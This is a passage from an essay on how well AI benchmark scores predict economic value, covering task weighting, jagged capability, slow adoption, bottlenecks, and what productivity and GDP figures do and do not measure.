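The firm does less of X than the benchmark, which reduces its loss by 1 point (50% of 2%). It does more of Y, which increases its loss by 15 points (50% of 30%). The net increase is 14 points, although the model performs exactly as well on each task as it did on the benchmark. A firm that did only X would lose just 2%, so a benchmark can also understate how well a model would perform in use.

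Gans uses this effect to connect several management decisions, starting with whether to adopt a system. A firm that could tolerate a 10% loss would buy this system because of its benchmark result and regret it, so it should first count how many tasks of each type it has. The count would also show which improvements to fund. Cutting the loss on Y from 30% to 20% improves the benchmark result by 1 point and the firm's result by 6. Eliminating the loss on X improves the benchmark result by 1.8 points and the firm's by 0.8. A developer who wants a better score would therefore work on X, although this firm needs work on Y. The firm should also concentrate its checking on Y. Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task so that buyers can apply their own weights.

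The firm might even want a lower-ranked model. One with a loss of 6% on X and 10% on Y would have a higher loss on the benchmark (6.4%) but a much lower loss at this firm (8.4%). If every model had the same weakness at Y, the benchmark could rank them correctly for the firm and still greatly understate the firm's losses.

*The benchmark trap* gives a similar example from weather forecasting. A model's global average score can improve while its forecasts get worse in the places where errors cost the most. No widely used benchmark weights forecasts by their importance to wind farms, partly because the data from those sites are private.

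The gentic.news article *Stanford & CMU Study* reports that researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found a severe mismatch between common benchmarks and the work people do. This mismatch may come from how AI research developed. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* suggests that researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, people working on language models generally didn't think the models could do economically useful work, so they may have deliberately chosen cheap, simple tasks as stand-ins for it. This explanation is fairly good news for the usefulness claim, because choosing better tasks could fix much of the problem.

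### Knowing where a model fails

Counting tasks helps only if the firm knows which ones the model does badly. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge resting on pillars. The planks are firm near a pillar but sag in the middle of a long gap. If half the gaps are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average gap is 5 meters. But long gaps make up 80% of the distance, so the average gap a person experiences while crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone who can't see the pillars and won't accept an average above 6 meters should therefore not cross.

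Doubling the number of pillars shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters and the average gap a person experiences to 3.4 meters, so the same person can now cross. The bridge is as uneven as before, with 80% of it still over the longer gaps. Gans gives this as one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

Someone who could see the pillars could instead have used only the short gaps. In Gans's model, this knowledge is most valuable while a system is too unreliable to use blindly, and becomes less valuable once the system is good enough to use everywhere. But people have to learn it from experience, which Gans shows can be slow when there are many kinds of task.

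Predicting economic value from a benchmark score assumes that people meet tasks at random, but firms choose which tasks to give a model. A firm that gives a model only the tasks it does well could see fewer errors than the benchmark suggests. This would be easier if the model failed predictably. Two models that each fail at a tenth of a firm's tasks have the same accuracy, but the firm can work around the failures only if they are always on the same tasks. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

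### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, are also the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They separate the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and its own obstacles:

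| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms |

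A benchmark measures only the first stage. The last stage can be slow, as it was when factories switched from steam to electricity. Early on, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor say electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity.

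*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes access to AI from use of it. Many people think AI is spreading much faster than it is because new models become available to hundreds of millions of users almost at once. But almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Surveys can also make adoption look deeper than it is. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

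The ChatGPT example also shows that a small product change can overcome an obstacle that had lasted nearly a year. With GPT-5, OpenAI began choosing the type of model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Greater capability can remove obstacles too. Epoch AI points out that chatbots became popular once they could hold a reasonable conversation on almost any topic, and programming agents once they could attempt almost any coding task. It guesses that the next jump in adoption will come when AI can use ordinary computer programs quickly and reliably.

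Narayanan and Kapoor think many obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better model can't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. This part of their argument is hard to dispute for hospitals and airports, but weaker for a small design firm that can change its software in an afternoon. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

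*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow effects wouldn't make AI similar to earlier technologies, since a gradual transformation can still be unlike any before it. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't challenge the prediction of slow adoption.

### Bottlenecks

A job usually combines several tasks, and an employer may still need a worker for the one task that AI can't do. One Useful Thing describes a study in which GPT-4.1 helped reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days, when it would traditionally take about 12 work-years. But the AI couldn't email the original researchers for unpublished data, as human reviewers do.

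The part that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If people still do half the work, replacing a fast model with an instant one raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 times to 2 times. The firm might therefore barely notice a large gain on a benchmark.

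The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They suggest that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If AI made reports almost free but a haircut took as long as ever, reports would become a tiny part of what people spend, so making them even cheaper would hardly raise total output.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tasks that AI speeds up are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already made many of them fast. They add that competition can cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, both do more work and neither is better off. Checking AI's output can also become a bottleneck. Murray, writing for MIT's business school, reports that AI can now produce code faster than people can review it, and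 that firms often release the code anyway.

Bottlenecks do more to keep a job in existence than to preserve the number of people doing it. If AI takes over 90% of the work of ten clerks, the remaining work is enough for one. The employer will keep all ten only if the total work grows tenfold, perhaps because lower prices bring in more customers.

Radiology shows that employment can grow even where AI is widely used. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Narayanan thinks the demand for radiologists doesn't come from any known ability in which they outperform AI, and that a job may be more than a bundle of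 tasks. The Mayo Clinic's growth is weak evidence, though, because it is only one hospital group and nobody knows how many radiologists it would have hired without AI.

Some bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. GPT-4.1 couldn't send email in the Cochrane study, but Andon Labs has since given AI agents email accounts and let them run companies. Removing the last bottleneck has the largest effect. In the table, a job that is 95% automated can be done at most 20 times as fast, but that limit disappears when AI takes over the final 5%. The economic effects of a steadily improving model could therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly.

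### What the economy-wide figures measure

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This shows how many people AI reaches, but someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as a programmer who uses it all day. AI companies' revenue is more informative, because customers who keep paying presumably expect to benefit. But they may gain much more or much less than they pay.

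Firms' use of AI was still limited at the start of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that this share should reach 22% within six months. These firms accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. But 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales, so an employee of one of these firms may never use it.

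The most relevant national measure of economic gains is productivity, or output per hour of work. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The figure doesn't show how much of that increase came from AI, because productivity also grew before firms used AI.

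A real gain from AI might also be too small to see in national figures. A rough estimate is

productivity gain = share of work hours that use AI × share of time saved in those hours

Narayanan estimates in a talk that AI is used in 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours and raises productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a time saving of 25%. Even the higher gain, spread over three years, would add only about 0.3 points a year. Quarterly productivity growth varies by far more than that for other reasons. Newsroom America lists first-reported annual rates of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% for the third. Narayanan's estimates of use are also old. If AI use reached 20% of hours with the same time saving, the gain would be 5 points, which would be easy to detect unless it was spread over many years.

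Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of goods and services, looks more impressive. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3%, or about 1.1% over the three months, up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision from 3.4% to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment was already growing at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 9.6% for software, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

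These figures mostly record spending on AI rather than gains from it. Suppose a company builds a data center for $100 million, spending $60 million on imported chips and $40 million on local construction. Investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the imports, because another country produced them, so GDP rises by $40 million whether or not anyone ever uses the data center.

Imports were a large part of the spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI-related goods slowed growth. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports that trade reduced growth by 3.2 percentage points, though that figure covers all goods and services.

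GDP also misses some of AI's benefits. If a free chatbot saves someone an evening of filling in forms, that person is better off, but GDP stays the same.

### Delayed gains or a weak link

Slow adoption gives a defender of the usefulness claim a reasonable excuse, because high scores could still lead to large gains later. But a delay with no end date would explain any disappointing figure. The alternative is that overall scores don't track economic value even after firms have adapted. The two explanations predict different patterns:

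| What to compare | If gains are only delayed | If scores don't track value |
|---|---|---|
| One model, over several years of use | Gains keep growing as firms reorganize | Gains soon level off |
| Firms that have adapted equally well but use different models | Higher-scoring models bring larger gains | Gains have little to do with the overall score |
| Occupations that have used AI equally long | Gains eventually appear in most of them | Gains stay in a few, even as scores rise |

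None of the national figures can be used to tell these patterns apart, because they combine all firms and models. The Census figures count firms that use AI but don't measure whether those firms gained from it. In METR's pilot, people worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, which fits the middle column, but the pilot covered individuals doing one task for eight hours.

The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* contrasts two explanations for why the speed-ups found in experiments haven't appeared in the wider economy: organizations are slow to redesign work, and the models are unreliable. Both could be true. A bank might need two years to redesign its loan department and then find that the model still makes too many mistakes to use there.

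A good test would follow many firms for several years, recording when each adopted AI, which model it used and how its output changed. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and would have grown faster anyway. A large company could avoid this by choosing at random which of its offices get a new model first. But it would have to keep the other offices waiting long enough for the first group to reorganize, and few companies would want to do that when a better model comes out every few months.
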